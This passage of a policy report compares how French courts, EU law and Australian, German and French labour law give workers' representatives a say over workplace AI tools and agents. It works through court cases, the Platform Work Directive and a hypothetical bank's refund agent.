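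The court interpreted "new technologies" broadly to include any technology that is new to the company, even if it is already common elsewhere and some employees have used AI on their own initiative. It also found that the assistant was likely to have a significant effect on working conditions and on the nature and amount of employees' work. The ruling therefore strengthens the Créteil court's view of what is new but does not settle what a council must prove when the effects are doubtful.

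This was probably the appeal in the Infopro Digital case. Appeals from Créteil go to the Paris court, the case number dates from 2025, and Infopro is a specialist publisher whose tools included ChatGPT and another called Digi. France Télévisions is also within the court's area, but its MedIAGen tool does not match the description. The appeal cannot have come from the CS Group or MetLife cases, because appeals from Nanterre go to Versailles. The match is still an inference, and the timing is odd because Infopro had completed its consultation and reopened its tools five months before the appeal ruling. The appeal judges may have been deciding only whether the original suspension was justified.

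Such disputes have continued since the ruling. On 30 September 2026, the union CFE-CGC gave formal notice of a dispute at RATP, the Paris public transport operator, over what it called a failure to consult staff representatives on AI, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026).

### What happened after the suspensions

The 2025 suspension at Infopro delayed the tools but apparently did not change them. In SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), the staff representatives say the court had required management to switch off every generative AI tool it had provided. They say management switched off only ChatGPT and Digi, and not until the end of August, about six weeks after the ruling.

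The consultation began in late September. An expert firm spent two months examining how different departments used AI, with contributions from many employees. It found that the company's plan was incomplete, that staff had too little information and no training, and that management did not know how AI would affect employees' jobs. Both works councils gave unfavourable opinions. Management rejected their requests for a charter on AI and for regular consultation during the project, and promised only a training plan. It restored access to both tools in December.

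The councils therefore gained a pause of just over three months, two detailed reports and some training. The most important loss for oversight was regular consultation, which the company refused, leaving no agreed occasion to discuss errors that appeared later. The councils could still go to court over another major decision, and the company soon made one that gave them reason to.

Less is known about the other companies. At France Télévisions, the union SUD FTV (2026) reported that fuller information on AI tests in the production department was being kept for a consultation of the central works council at the end of May 2026. In that account, the union does not mention MedIAGen or say whether the broadcaster changed the platform. There appears to be no public record of what MetLife or CS Group did with their tools after consulting.

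### Court-ordered tests at Infopro

In May 2026 Infopro announced that it would abolish all 19 sub-editor posts across its 26 publications and use AI instead. Sub-editors correct, check and lay out articles. *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (Bouvines, 2026) reports that management had found possible new positions for only 12 of the sub-editors. The company demonstrated the AI tool to staff representatives only after it had opened the redundancy procedure.

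Jérôme Ribault, a union delegate who attended the demonstration, said the tool corrected spelling and typography, suggested a rewrite and was supposed to check facts. But the fact check only highlighted factual statements, and the rewrite made the article longer. The company was still testing the tool. Monnier (2026), in *Médias : la bataille des salariés d'Infopro contre l'agent IA de la direction*, calls it an AI agent, though the functions Ribault described would make it a fairly limited one.

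Gisi's works council went back to the Créteil court in July. It argued that the company had not measured the sub-editors' existing workload or run a realistic simulation, and had ignored the differences between magazines. Management had accepted that people would still need to check the AI's output but, according to the council, had not counted the extra work this would create. An expert report supported the council's warnings about overload and falling quality.

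In September the court suspended both the reorganisation and the dismissal of Gisi's eight sub-editors (Boursorama, *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*, 2026). *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA* (Paquette, 2026) reports that the company had to test the tool in real working conditions and produce dummy issues of its magazines to establish which of the sub-editors' tasks the AI could do. The penalty for failing to comply was €8,000 a day for three months, far more than in the earlier cases.

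This order went further than the six rulings on consultation because it required the employer to produce evidence of how well the software worked. The legal reason was still the risk to employees' health, so the tests had to measure the work left for people. But a dummy issue full of invented facts or clumsy headlines would show the tool's errors as well as the hours needed to correct them. At the Commonwealth Bank, the union had to challenge the claim about the voice bot without such a test.

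The order does not require Infopro to abandon the tool if the results are poor. The company could assign more people to check the AI's work, or keep some of the sub-editors, and then present a revised plan.

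## European Union law on informing and consulting workers about AI

The Paris judge who suspended the rollout of France Télévisions' AI platform relied partly on Directive 2002/14/EC, which sets the European Union's minimum rules on consultation. Later EU laws added duties for personal data and AI systems, but the most demanding applies only to platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo.

These laws are either regulations or directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, binds companies directly. A directive requires each member state to pass its own laws to achieve a certain result, so a company's duties depend on what its national parliament has enacted.

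### The 2002 directive on information and consultation

Each member state chooses whether to apply Directive 2002/14/EC to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20, according to the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, *EU general rules on employee information and consultation*. A wholesaler with 45 employees on one site would therefore have to consult them in some countries but not in others.

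The directive does not mention AI or any other technology. The part most relevant to AI agents covers decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes in work organisation or in contractual relations". Introducing the wholesaler's invoice agent would probably qualify, but raising its payment limit probably would not. Unlike Australia's model term, the directive has no closed list of effects, so national courts have more discretion to decide which changes are substantial.

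The rules on timing are vague. Representatives must receive information early enough to study it properly and prepare for the consultation, which must take place at an "appropriate" time. The directive doesn't expressly require the employer to wait before deciding. However, for substantial changes the two sides must talk with the aim of reaching agreement, and an employer would struggle to show that aim if it had already signed the supplier's contract and fixed the launch date.

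Consultation must aim at agreement only on decisions "within the scope of the employer's powers", a phrase that EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, repeats in its summary. This limit could cause trouble in multinational groups. If a parent company in another country configures one agent for all its subsidiaries, local managers may say they have no power to change the agent's permissions.

An employer can require representatives to keep confidential information secret. It can also refuse to disclose information, or to consult about it, if doing so would seriously harm the business, judged by objective criteria. Member states must provide a way to challenge such a refusal. A works council that was refused the supplier's test report could at least use that procedure, whereas Australia's model term provides no equivalent.

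The European Union left penalties to the member states, so a French works council may get an AI tool suspended while one in another country may only see its employer fined. Under the European Commission's original 1998 proposal, if an employer seriously breached its duties, decisions that directly ended or substantially changed people's employment would have had no legal effect until the employer put the breach right. National governments removed this from the final text.

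Employees of a private company cannot normally enforce the directive itself. In a 2014 case about a French association that had left some staff out of its headcount, the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive could not override the French rule allowing this in a dispute between private parties, even though the rule breached the directive. Workers in a country with a weak consultation law have to press for a better law or, in some circumstances, sue the state for compensation.

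### The AI Act's duty to inform

Article 26(7) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a "high-risk" AI system at the workplace. The Act permits high-risk systems but subjects them to strict rules.

The employer only has to tell them that they will be subject to the system. It does not have to share test results, explain which permissions the system has, or listen to a reply. A short notice sent the day before launch might therefore be enough, unless national law requires more. The article also doesn't require a new notice each time the supplier replaces the underlying model.

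Annex III of the Act lists high-risk employment uses, including recruiting and selecting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating people's performance. Allocating tasks counts only if the system bases the allocation on individual behaviour or personal traits.

Most agents in a typical company would fall outside this list. An agent that answers customers, writes software or pays invoices does not become high-risk just because employees work with it. The wholesaler's agent could send each doubtful invoice to the next free clerk without triggering the duty. But if it chose or scored clerks by how quickly they had approved earlier payments, the employer would probably have to inform them.

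Some agents are high-risk for reasons unrelated to employment. One example, listed separately, is an agent that a bank uses to assess whether consumers can repay a loan. The people subject to that agent are the bank's customers, so the loan officers who work beside it would probably have no right to be told about it under article 26(7), even though they may be the first to notice if it rejects sensible applications.

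Another exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts job applications into folders by vacancy might qualify. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so it would not cover one that predicts how well each applicant will perform.

An employer that finds a new use for an ordinary agent may take on much heavier duties. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier sold the agent only for processing invoices, and a manager then sets it up to rank clerks for redundancy. By changing the agent's intended purpose, the company could become its "provider" under the Act and have to meet the documentation, testing and risk management requirements that normally fall on the developer. A works council could use this rule to argue against the ranking.

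The other paragraphs of article 26 deal more directly with oversight. An employer using a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system works. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities.

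Representatives have no right under the Act to inspect those logs or order the suspension. The notice is useful to them mainly because it establishes that the system is high-risk and that the employer therefore owes these other duties. They can then ask who is responsible for oversight and whether that person has time to do it. In Germany or France, they could ask the same questions during a consultation under national law, which the Act leaves in place. The Act also allows member states to adopt rules that protect workers better.

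An employer that breaches article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or three percent of its worldwide annual turnover, far more than the €10,000 a German employer risks for withholding information from its works council. But a public authority decides whether to act. Workers can complain to it but cannot use article 26(7) to postpone a launch the way French works councils have used the Labour Code.

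None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Even then, the Act will generally exempt private companies' systems that were already on the market, until their design changes significantly. An employer that installs a recruitment agent in 2026 might therefore not have to tell anyone about it under this article for years.

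### Data protection and employees' views

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires an organisation to assess the risk in writing before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Under article 35(9), the organisation must also seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate".

This could give employees an early say over an agent's logs. If the wholesaler's records of clerks' approval times amount to systematic surveillance, the company would probably need an assessment before switching on the agent, and the clerks could suggest measuring only team averages. The company must review the assessment when the risk changes, for instance if managers later want to use the data in appraisals.

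However, the duty applies only "where appropriate", so the employer makes the first judgement about whether to consult, and may also refuse to protect commercial interests or security. In guidance from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities told organisations to record their reasons if they decide not to seek views, or if they go ahead against the views they receive. The guidance recommends publishing at least a summary of the assessment, but the GDPR does not entitle employees to a copy. Fines for breaching article 35 can reach €10 million or two percent of worldwide turnover.

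Article 35(9) of the GDPR also covers customers, unlike the rest of the consultation rules. If an insurer's agent reads medical claims, the insurer may have to seek the views of patients or a group that represents them. That consultation would be about their data and would not give patients a vote on how much the agent may approve by itself. A patient whose claim the agent wrongly rejects has other rights under the GDPR.

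The GDPR also lets individuals request their own data, and Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. If so, employees would lose a way to check what an employer says about a system, and those without a works council often have no other way to do so.

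Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that an AI system may comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They add that employees may be expected to produce more because they have AI, even if they spend much of their time correcting its errors.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest in EU law to giving workers continuing oversight of automated systems. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website and use software to supervise people or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

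Legislators had rating and dispatch algorithms in mind, but the directive's definitions are broad enough to cover AI agents. For example, a food delivery platform might use an agent to settle complaints. When a customer reports that a meal never arrived, the agent refunds the price, charges it to the courier and lowers the courier's rating. The directive applies to this agent because it makes decisions about couriers' earnings. If the agent only paid refunds from the platform's money and kept no record of the courier, the directive would not apply, even if the agent accepted many false complaints.

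#### Consultation before the system changes

Under article 13, a platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce these systems or substantially change how it uses them. Unlike under the 2002 directive, the representatives don't have to prove that the change would reorganise anybody's work. Letting the agent charge couriers €50 per complaint instead of €10 could be a substantial change in its use, even though the couriers would deliver meals as before. The other laws would rarely require consultation when an agent's powers increase.

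The platform must also provide detailed information before it starts using a system, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever representatives ask. The information must include the main factors behind the system's decisions and their relative importance. The couriers' representatives could learn, for example, how much weight the agent gives to what a customer says compared with the courier's location data. When the platform assesses the risks to workers' data, it must seek their views, which the GDPR requires only "where appropriate". It must also give the assessment to their representatives.

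The representatives may choose an expert if they need help examining the matter. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. A German works council can get a paid AI expert in a much smaller company. Member states may also limit how often representatives can request an expert, which could be a problem if the platform updates its agent every few weeks.

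Where workers have no representatives, the platform must inform them directly, but the directive does not require it to consult them. Workers will often lack representatives, because couriers often work alone and many never meet a colleague. The directive therefore requires platforms to provide private channels for people to contact each other and their representatives.

#### Evaluation and the duty to stop a system

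Article 10 continues to apply after a system is launched. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect the people who work through it, including their working conditions and equal treatment. It must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results.

The platform must also employ enough people to oversee the systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection is valuable wherever humans approve decisions. Without it, an employee who reversed a fifth of an agent's decisions could expect trouble from a manager who had promised savings, because the reversals would make the agent look worse and the department slower.

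If its oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination at work, or if the system's decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, "including, if appropriate, a modification" of the system or an end to its use. None of the consultation rules in Australia, Germany or France contains, in this form, a legal duty to reconfigure or withdraw an agent because of how it has behaved.

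The platform still decides which steps are appropriate. If the complaints agent unlawfully deducts money from couriers, the platform could propose to keep the agent and have a person approve every deduction. The workers' representatives could object, but they have no veto and would need a court or regulator to enforce the duty. Article 10 also does not require the platform to fix an agent that is merely unreliable, such as one that often refunds dishonest customers but never breaches a courier's rights.

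Two years is also a long time between evaluations of an AI agent. The supplier might replace its model several times in that period, and couriers might lose thousands of euros through a fault that appeared in the first month. The directive requires regular evaluation and sets two years only as the maximum interval, so representatives could press for an evaluation after every major update, though the platform could refuse.

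Individual complaints may reveal errors much sooner. Only a person may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must respond to the request within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation. A union that collected the results of these reviews could estimate how often the system was wrong.

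Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that suggests such reviews are worth having. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at some point, and nearly half of those had later been cleared of wrongdoing. These are the workers' own reports from outside the EU, so they are only a rough guide to error rates. But they do show the kind of mistake a company may not notice until the affected worker objects.

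#### Who gets these rights

Only platform workers who are employees have the right to consultation. Self-employed people get some of the other protections, including information and human review. Most platforms treat their couriers and drivers as self-employed, so the directive's presumption that people are employees if the platform controls their work also affects who has the right to be consulted about the software. The platform can still try to prove that they are self-employed. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Commission estimate that platforms misclassify one in five workers.

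Data protection authorities can fine platforms up to €20 million or four percent of worldwide turnover for breaching the rules on information, human oversight and review. The directive again lets member states set the penalties for failing to consult. A platform may therefore face a heavier penalty for explaining its agent poorly than for ignoring the couriers' representatives altogether.

The directive's greatest limit is that it covers only platforms. A supermarket chain could use the same agent to assign jobs to its own van drivers and rate them, and would normally have none of these duties. Its drivers would depend on the 2002 directive, the GDPR, the delayed AI Act and national law.

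### The countries that met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consulting on the changes or had published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

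Simet and Bacciarelli reported a day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had urged the government to present a bill in time (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). France was drafting its law, but its labour minister had said it would be late. Unions also warned that some countries planned to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*).

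Couriers in the other 23 countries cannot simply rely on the directive against a private platform, for the same reason that employees cannot enforce the 2002 directive. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that, on the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments that don't to the Court of Justice. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in protecting whistleblowers, but the money from such fines goes to the EU, not to the people who lacked protection.

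Existing laws can still have an effect in the meantime. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In both cases the remedy came after the software had harmed people. Consulting workers beforehand is meant to find harmful rules in the software while the company can still remove them cheaply.

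### The plan to cover every workplace

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Algorithmic management means using software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks or assessing performance. Parliament wanted employers to inform workers about these systems and consult them on those that affect matters such as pay and working time. It also wanted a person to make decisions such as whether to dismiss a worker. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so the request does not bind employers.

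Algorithmic management is already common outside platforms. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), published by the Finnish unions' Brussels office, cites Eurofound's finding that software tracks the performance of 19 percent of EU workers, allocates tasks to 18 percent and sets the working hours of 10 percent. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized companies in which 42 percent used AI or algorithmic management.

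The Commission has responded with plans for a Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers in two stages, as the EU treaties require for social legislation. Twelve union bodies and 22 employer organisations replied to the first stage, in December 2025 and January 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The second ended on 28 September. The Commission is considering five subjects: AI at work, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. In August it was still unclear whether it would propose new measures on all five, and whether they would form a single directive (Angene, 2026, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*).

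The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management and AI in its reply to the first consultation (ETUC, 2026). In *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*, it asked for a law based on the "human-in-control" principle. UNI Europa, the federation for service workers' unions, told Finunions that workers must be involved at every stage, including before an employer introduces a new system.

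BusinessEurope, the largest European employers' federation, has opposed new legislation on the subject. It argues that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already deal with the risks, and that companies need simpler rules. In 2020, however, it signed a framework agreement on digitalisation with the ETUC that includes the human-in-control principle. The two sides agree on the principle but disagree about whether to make it law or leave companies and unions to apply it in their own way.

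The employers are right that the current laws overlap. A company introducing an agent that reorganises a whole department may already have to consult under the 2002 directive, assess the privacy risks and inform staff under the AI Act. Their argument is weaker for smaller changes. If a warehouse adds a new factor to the score that decides who gets the best shifts, this may not be "substantial" enough for the 2002 directive, and the AI Act requires no discussion of it. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that some management software falls outside the AI Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

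Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before and during a system's use, and to suspend harmful systems. They doubt that consultation is enough, because people who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. They call for collective bargaining over its introduction and design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. The experiment is better evidence than the OECD's earlier surveys, but it covered only three firms, and neither the experiment nor the surveys show whether the systems made fewer mistakes.

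A law on algorithmic management would also leave out many AI agents. It would cover an agent that schedules shifts or scores employees, and probably the part of the wholesaler's agent that measures approval times. It would not cover the same agent's power to pay suppliers, because paying a supplier is not a decision about a worker. To cover that power, the Commission would have to extend the Act to systems that employees must supervise or correct, and neither the ETUC nor Parliament has made that its main demand.

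According to EFBWW, the European federation of construction unions, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December to demand a strong Quality Jobs Act, mainly because of subcontracting. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reports that the Commission is due to publish its proposal on 15 December and that unions have already asked it to rework the text. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on it. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws, and most countries missed that deadline. At the same pace, employees in ordinary companies would get their new rights at the end of 2031.

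## An AI agent followed from pilot to withdrawal under each law

Until the European Union adopts new rules, employees in ordinary companies depend mainly on national law. This section compares the Australian, German and French rules using a hypothetical bank with 2,000 staff that buys an AI agent to settle disputed card payments. When a customer reports a payment they don't recognise, the agent reads the claim and checks the account. It then pays a refund, refuses one, or passes the case to an employee. It may refund up to $500 on its own (€500 in Germany and France).

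The bank in this example and its figures are invented, but banks already automate this kind of work. iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities* reports that about 15,000 of the 20 million payments the Commonwealth Bank processes each day end in a dispute. The Commonwealth Bank wanted customers to resolve these digitally because its alerts about suspicious payments would otherwise prompt more calls than it could easily handle. In April 2026 it announced an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to intercept them (CommBank 2026). Staff have final approval of those rules, according to MPA's *CommBank rolls out AI agent as it probes $1bn mortgage fraud*. The invented bank's agent has more freedom because it can pay out money without anyone's approval.

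In this example, the Australian bank has an enterprise agreement with the current model consultation term, and the German and French banks have works councils. The disputes team has 140 people, who each settle about ten claims a day.

### The pilot

The bank first runs the agent on last year's closed disputes. No employee's work changes, so an Australian or French bank would probably not have to consult anyone yet. A German bank that is already planning to use the agent must inform its works council and consult it on the plan.

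The agent then enters a three-month pilot on live claims, in which 12 employees check each decision before it takes effect. The Australian bank can argue that its duty to consult on major change has not begun because it has made no definite decision. Safety law may apply earlier. If the checking could harm the employees' health, for example by overloading them, the bank must consult them and any health and safety representative first. A trained representative could order the bank to consult, but the pilot could continue in the meantime.

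The German bank needs the works council's agreement, or a conciliation committee's ruling, because the pilot records which employee checked each decision. If the bank has neither, the council can ask a court to stop the pilot. The council can also limit its agreement to three months, so that the bank has to present results before it continues.

In France, whether the bank must consult the works council before the pilot depends on whether it has already decided to use the agent. If it asks volunteers to compare two products, it is probably only running a test. If it has already chosen the agent and assigned the 12 employees to it, a judge could treat the pilot as the first stage of deployment and suspend it until the bank has consulted the council. The council can also argue for consultation because the pilot keeps records of who checked what.

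### Permissions and approval limits

After the pilot, the bank decides to deploy the agent and sets its permissions. An employee must approve any refund above $500, but the agent can refuse a refund of any size without approval. Managers designed the limits to protect the bank's money, and a refusal costs the bank nothing.

Suppose that in the pilot, the 12 checkers overturned 2 percent of the agent's refunds but 9 percent of its refusals. Employee representatives who saw those figures could ask for a person to review refusals. In Australia, the figures are probably part of the "relevant information" that the bank must provide, unless it can call them commercially sensitive. A German works council can demand them. A French one may have to go to court if the bank leaves them out.

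None of the three laws lets employees insist on the review. The Australian bank must consult once its decision is definite, because disputes staff will need retraining. The staff have to present their request as a way to reduce harm to themselves, for instance by saying that they will have to take the complaints. The German works council can raise the matter while the bank is still planning, but its veto covers employee data and health, not refusals. It could offer to sign an agreement on those two subjects quickly in return for the review. The French works council can include the demand in its opinion, and the bank must give reasons if it rejects it.

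### The launch and the override logs

From launch, the agent's log records every decision and every employee override, with the employee's name and the time taken. The bank needs this information because a rise in overrides is an early sign that the agent is making more mistakes. A manager could also use it to identify the employee who overrides the agent most often and question that person about working slowly.

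The German bank cannot start the log without the works council's agreement or a committee ruling. The French bank must consult before deciding to use it. In Australia, the model term gives employees no separate right to be heard about the log, although they can discuss its effects on them as part of the larger change. Australian safety law requires consultation if the surveillance may harm their health. Once section 21A is in force in New South Wales, the bank there will also have to consider whether the surveillance is excessive.

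EU law adds little at this stage, because settling card disputes is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses and the Act's duty to inform employees does not apply until December 2027.

Surveillance can also make the override data unreliable. Employees who expect criticism for each override may start accepting doubtful refusals, so the override rate falls and managers conclude that the agent has improved. Promising not to discipline anyone for overriding the agent in good faith would therefore protect the bank's monitoring as well as its staff. The EU's Platform Work Directive already requires platforms to give such protection, and employee representatives in a bank could ask for the same.

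### The supplier replaces the model

Four months after launch, the supplier replaces the agent's language model after giving the bank a week's notice. The bank has not changed any settings, but the agent now requires more proof from customers and rejects more claims.

The Australian duty to consult on major change applies only once the employer has made a decision, and here the bank has made none. Safety law requires the bank to review its controls before an update likely to bring new health risks, but if it has not tested the new model, it may not know that the update will bring them. The German works council has no veto unless the new model records more about employees. In France, the bank could cite the ruling on France Télévisions' human resources chatbot and argue that the new model adds no functions likely to affect staff.

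Changing a model can make a large difference. The Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, told iTnews that a new version of its chatbot had gained 20 percentage points in what it could do "just with the model improvements". A new model that suited a task badly could presumably make an agent worse by as much. The Commonwealth Bank was launching the new version itself, so it could have consulted staff on that decision, whereas the imagined bank only received an email.

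The bank could create such a decision through a contract clause that let it keep the old model until it had run the new one on the pilot's test cases and shown employees the results. Kintz and colleagues advise firms to assess the risks of depending on a supplier and to run their own system if necessary. A bank that ran its own model would choose when to replace it, though this would be expensive for a firm of 2,000 people. German and French representatives can ask for the clause before the bank signs the contract, but Australian employees may not hear of the agent until afterwards.

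### A higher limit and 60 fewer jobs

Ten months after launch, the bank raises the refund limit to $2,000. The agent now settles 600 claims a day by itself, which used to take 60 employees, and the bank decides to cut 60 jobs.

In Australia, the higher limit alone would probably not count as a major change, but the job cuts would almost certainly trigger consultation. The bank must then explain its reasons for the cuts, which gives employees their first legal opportunity to discuss the higher limit that led to them. If the bank doesn't consult them properly, it loses the genuine redundancy defence, and a court can order it to delay the cuts.

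The German works council has no veto over the limit. It may also have to argue that the bank must negotiate over the cuts at all, since 60 jobs are only three percent of the workforce. Its case is stronger if most of the jobs are at one site, or if it can show that the agent is an entirely new working method. Even then, it can obtain compensation but cannot prevent the cuts. Either way, the bank must consult the council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The bank also needs the council's agreement to any guidelines for choosing who leaves.

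The French bank must consult its works council before it decides. After the 2026 Infopro ruling on sub-editors, a judge might also suspend the cuts until the bank has tested how much work the agent would leave for the remaining staff. The works council would have to show a risk to those employees' health, as Infopro's did.

### The wrong refusals

Two months later, customers start calling about subscriptions they had cancelled. The companies kept charging them, and the agent refused their claims because the customers had once agreed to the payments. Staff collect 70 such cases in two weeks and ask the bank to halt the agent.

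In all three countries, the bank may refuse. Australian employees have no right to be consulted, because the bank has made no new decision and the harm to its customers is to their finances rather than their health. If callers become abusive, a health and safety representative can ask for a review. In an extreme case, the representative could direct staff to stop work. Calls would then go unanswered, but the agent would continue to refuse claims.

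The German works council can demand the error figures and propose a halt, but it can insist on a halt only if it negotiated that right earlier. If the council's agreement allowed the agent for a fixed period, the bank would soon need the council's consent again. The French works council can raise the errors with management. When French judges have suspended AI tools, they have mostly done so because the employer had not consulted properly, so a court is less likely to suspend the agent if the bank followed the procedure, however badly the agent performs.

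The job cuts have also made halting the agent more disruptive. The 80 remaining employees can settle 800 claims a day. Without the agent, another 600 a day would go unanswered, or 3,000 in a working week, and customers with valid claims would wait longer for their money.

Staff might do better to ask the bank to withdraw only the agent's power to refuse claims. The agent would still pay refunds but send every intended refusal to a person. If it refuses a fifth of its claims, a person would have to review 120 cases a day, which is work for 12 people. The bank could make this change within days if it had kept a few trained employees in other departments. Representatives could have asked for such a reserve during the talks about the 60 jobs.

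The table shows the duties at each event. The bank can stop the agent at any time, so the last column lists only others who might stop it.

| Event | Australia | Germany | France | Who else could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on live claims | Consult staff if their health may be affected | Consult works council; get its agreement to staff records | Consult if this is the first stage of deployment or allows checks on staff | German or French court, if the bank skipped a required step |
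| Permissions and $500 limit | Consult after the definite decision to deploy | Consult; agreement only on staff data and health | Consult before deciding | Court in any of the three, until the bank has consulted |
| Launch with override logs | Consult on effects on staff, including health | Agreement or committee ruling on the logs | Consult before deciding to use the logs | Court in any of the three, if the bank skipped a required step |
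| New model from supplier | Usually no duty, unless it brings health risks | Usually no veto, unless it records more about staff | Usually no duty, unless new functions affect staff | Usually nobody |
| $2,000 limit and 60 fewer jobs | Consult after the decision | Consult before each dismissal; perhaps negotiate over the cuts | Consult before deciding | Court may delay the cuts; the higher limit is harder to stop |
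| Wrong refusals | No duty over customers' money; review if staff health is at risk | Works council may propose a halt | Works council may raise the errors | Usually nobody; a safety inspector if there is a serious and immediate health risk |

### Small steps at the Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission has its own AI agents. In its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, published in February 2025, the Commission said it was exploring AI for tasks such as summarising documents, transcribing interviews and redacting information, but it did not list any agents. According to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, a web page that tracks changes to the statement, an October 2026 version added agents for administrative work and disclosed that AI helps with the first assessment and sorting of enterprise agreements.

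*How the Fair Work Commission Deployed Agentic AI in Weeks, Not Years*, a case study by the supplier, Workato, describes how quickly the Commission's use of agents grew. The Commission's technology team tried to build and deploy its first agent on the first day of its training. An IT support agent now checks the equipment in 59 hearing rooms several times a day. Employees used to do this once a day by logging in to four separate portals. The same agent helps set up accounts for new staff and gives employees access to systems from overseas. A newer agent, built within a week, gathers information on a case, often from more than 30 files, and writes a report in two minutes, a task that used to take staff at least an hour. An agent for the public contact centre is in development.

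Few of these steps would look like a major change by itself, but together they take the agent from checking video equipment to summarising the cases of people who say their employers dismissed them unfairly. A mistake in checking equipment might delay a hearing, but a mistake in a summary could hide a fact from the person deciding the case. The Commission does not let generative AI make decisions under the Fair Work Act, so a member would still have a chance to notice the mistake. Staff who once read all 30 files would have been more likely to notice it, but after a year of two-minute reports they may no longer know the files well enough. The Commission could ask them to compile one report in 20 by hand and compare the results.

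An internal committee approves the Commission's AI projects, monitors the tools after launch and keeps a register of them. The 2025 statement gives staff representatives no part in this. Workato's case study quotes the chief technology officer, Joshua Pope, on what frontline staff thought of the contact centre plan. It mentions no formal consultation, but a marketing article might leave that out. Neither the statement nor the case study reports any errors by the agents.

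Kintz and colleagues recommend growing in small steps, so a consultation duty that applies only to large changes has the least effect on firms that follow expert advice.

A works agreement or enterprise agreement could deal with this by measuring each change against the settings the two sides last discussed. If the bank raised its limit from $500 to $600, then $750 and then $1,000, the third increase would count as a doubling and reopen the talks. A broader description of the agent's autonomy would work less well. Kintz and colleagues grade autonomy in four steps, and the third covers agents that act largely alone but need a person's approval for certain decisions. The bank's agent would fit that description whether its limit was $500 or $50,000.

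### What representatives can see and understand

If each of the 80 people in the disputes team hears about one wrong refusal by the agent in a week, each may think it was an exception. A representative who collects their reports has 80 cases and can see that most involve cancelled subscriptions. The bank could find the same pattern in its log, but only if someone thought to search for it.

The representative also needs the log to learn how common the error is, and probably needs help reading it. That help will be hardest to get in Australia, where the employer doesn't have to pay for it. Read-only access to the log would help in all three countries, as would a monthly count of refusals, overrides and successful complaints. The count would contain no employee names and few business secrets, so the bank would have little reason to withhold it.

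General assurances from an employer are much less useful. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the agency that enforces Australian pay rules, uses agents to write, test and review software. ADAPT's *How the Fair Work Ombudsman is doing agentic software development* quotes a description of the process as "agentic, but it's not autonomous", with people in command. A representative given this assurance should ask how many of the agents' changes a person reads and how many only another agent reviews.

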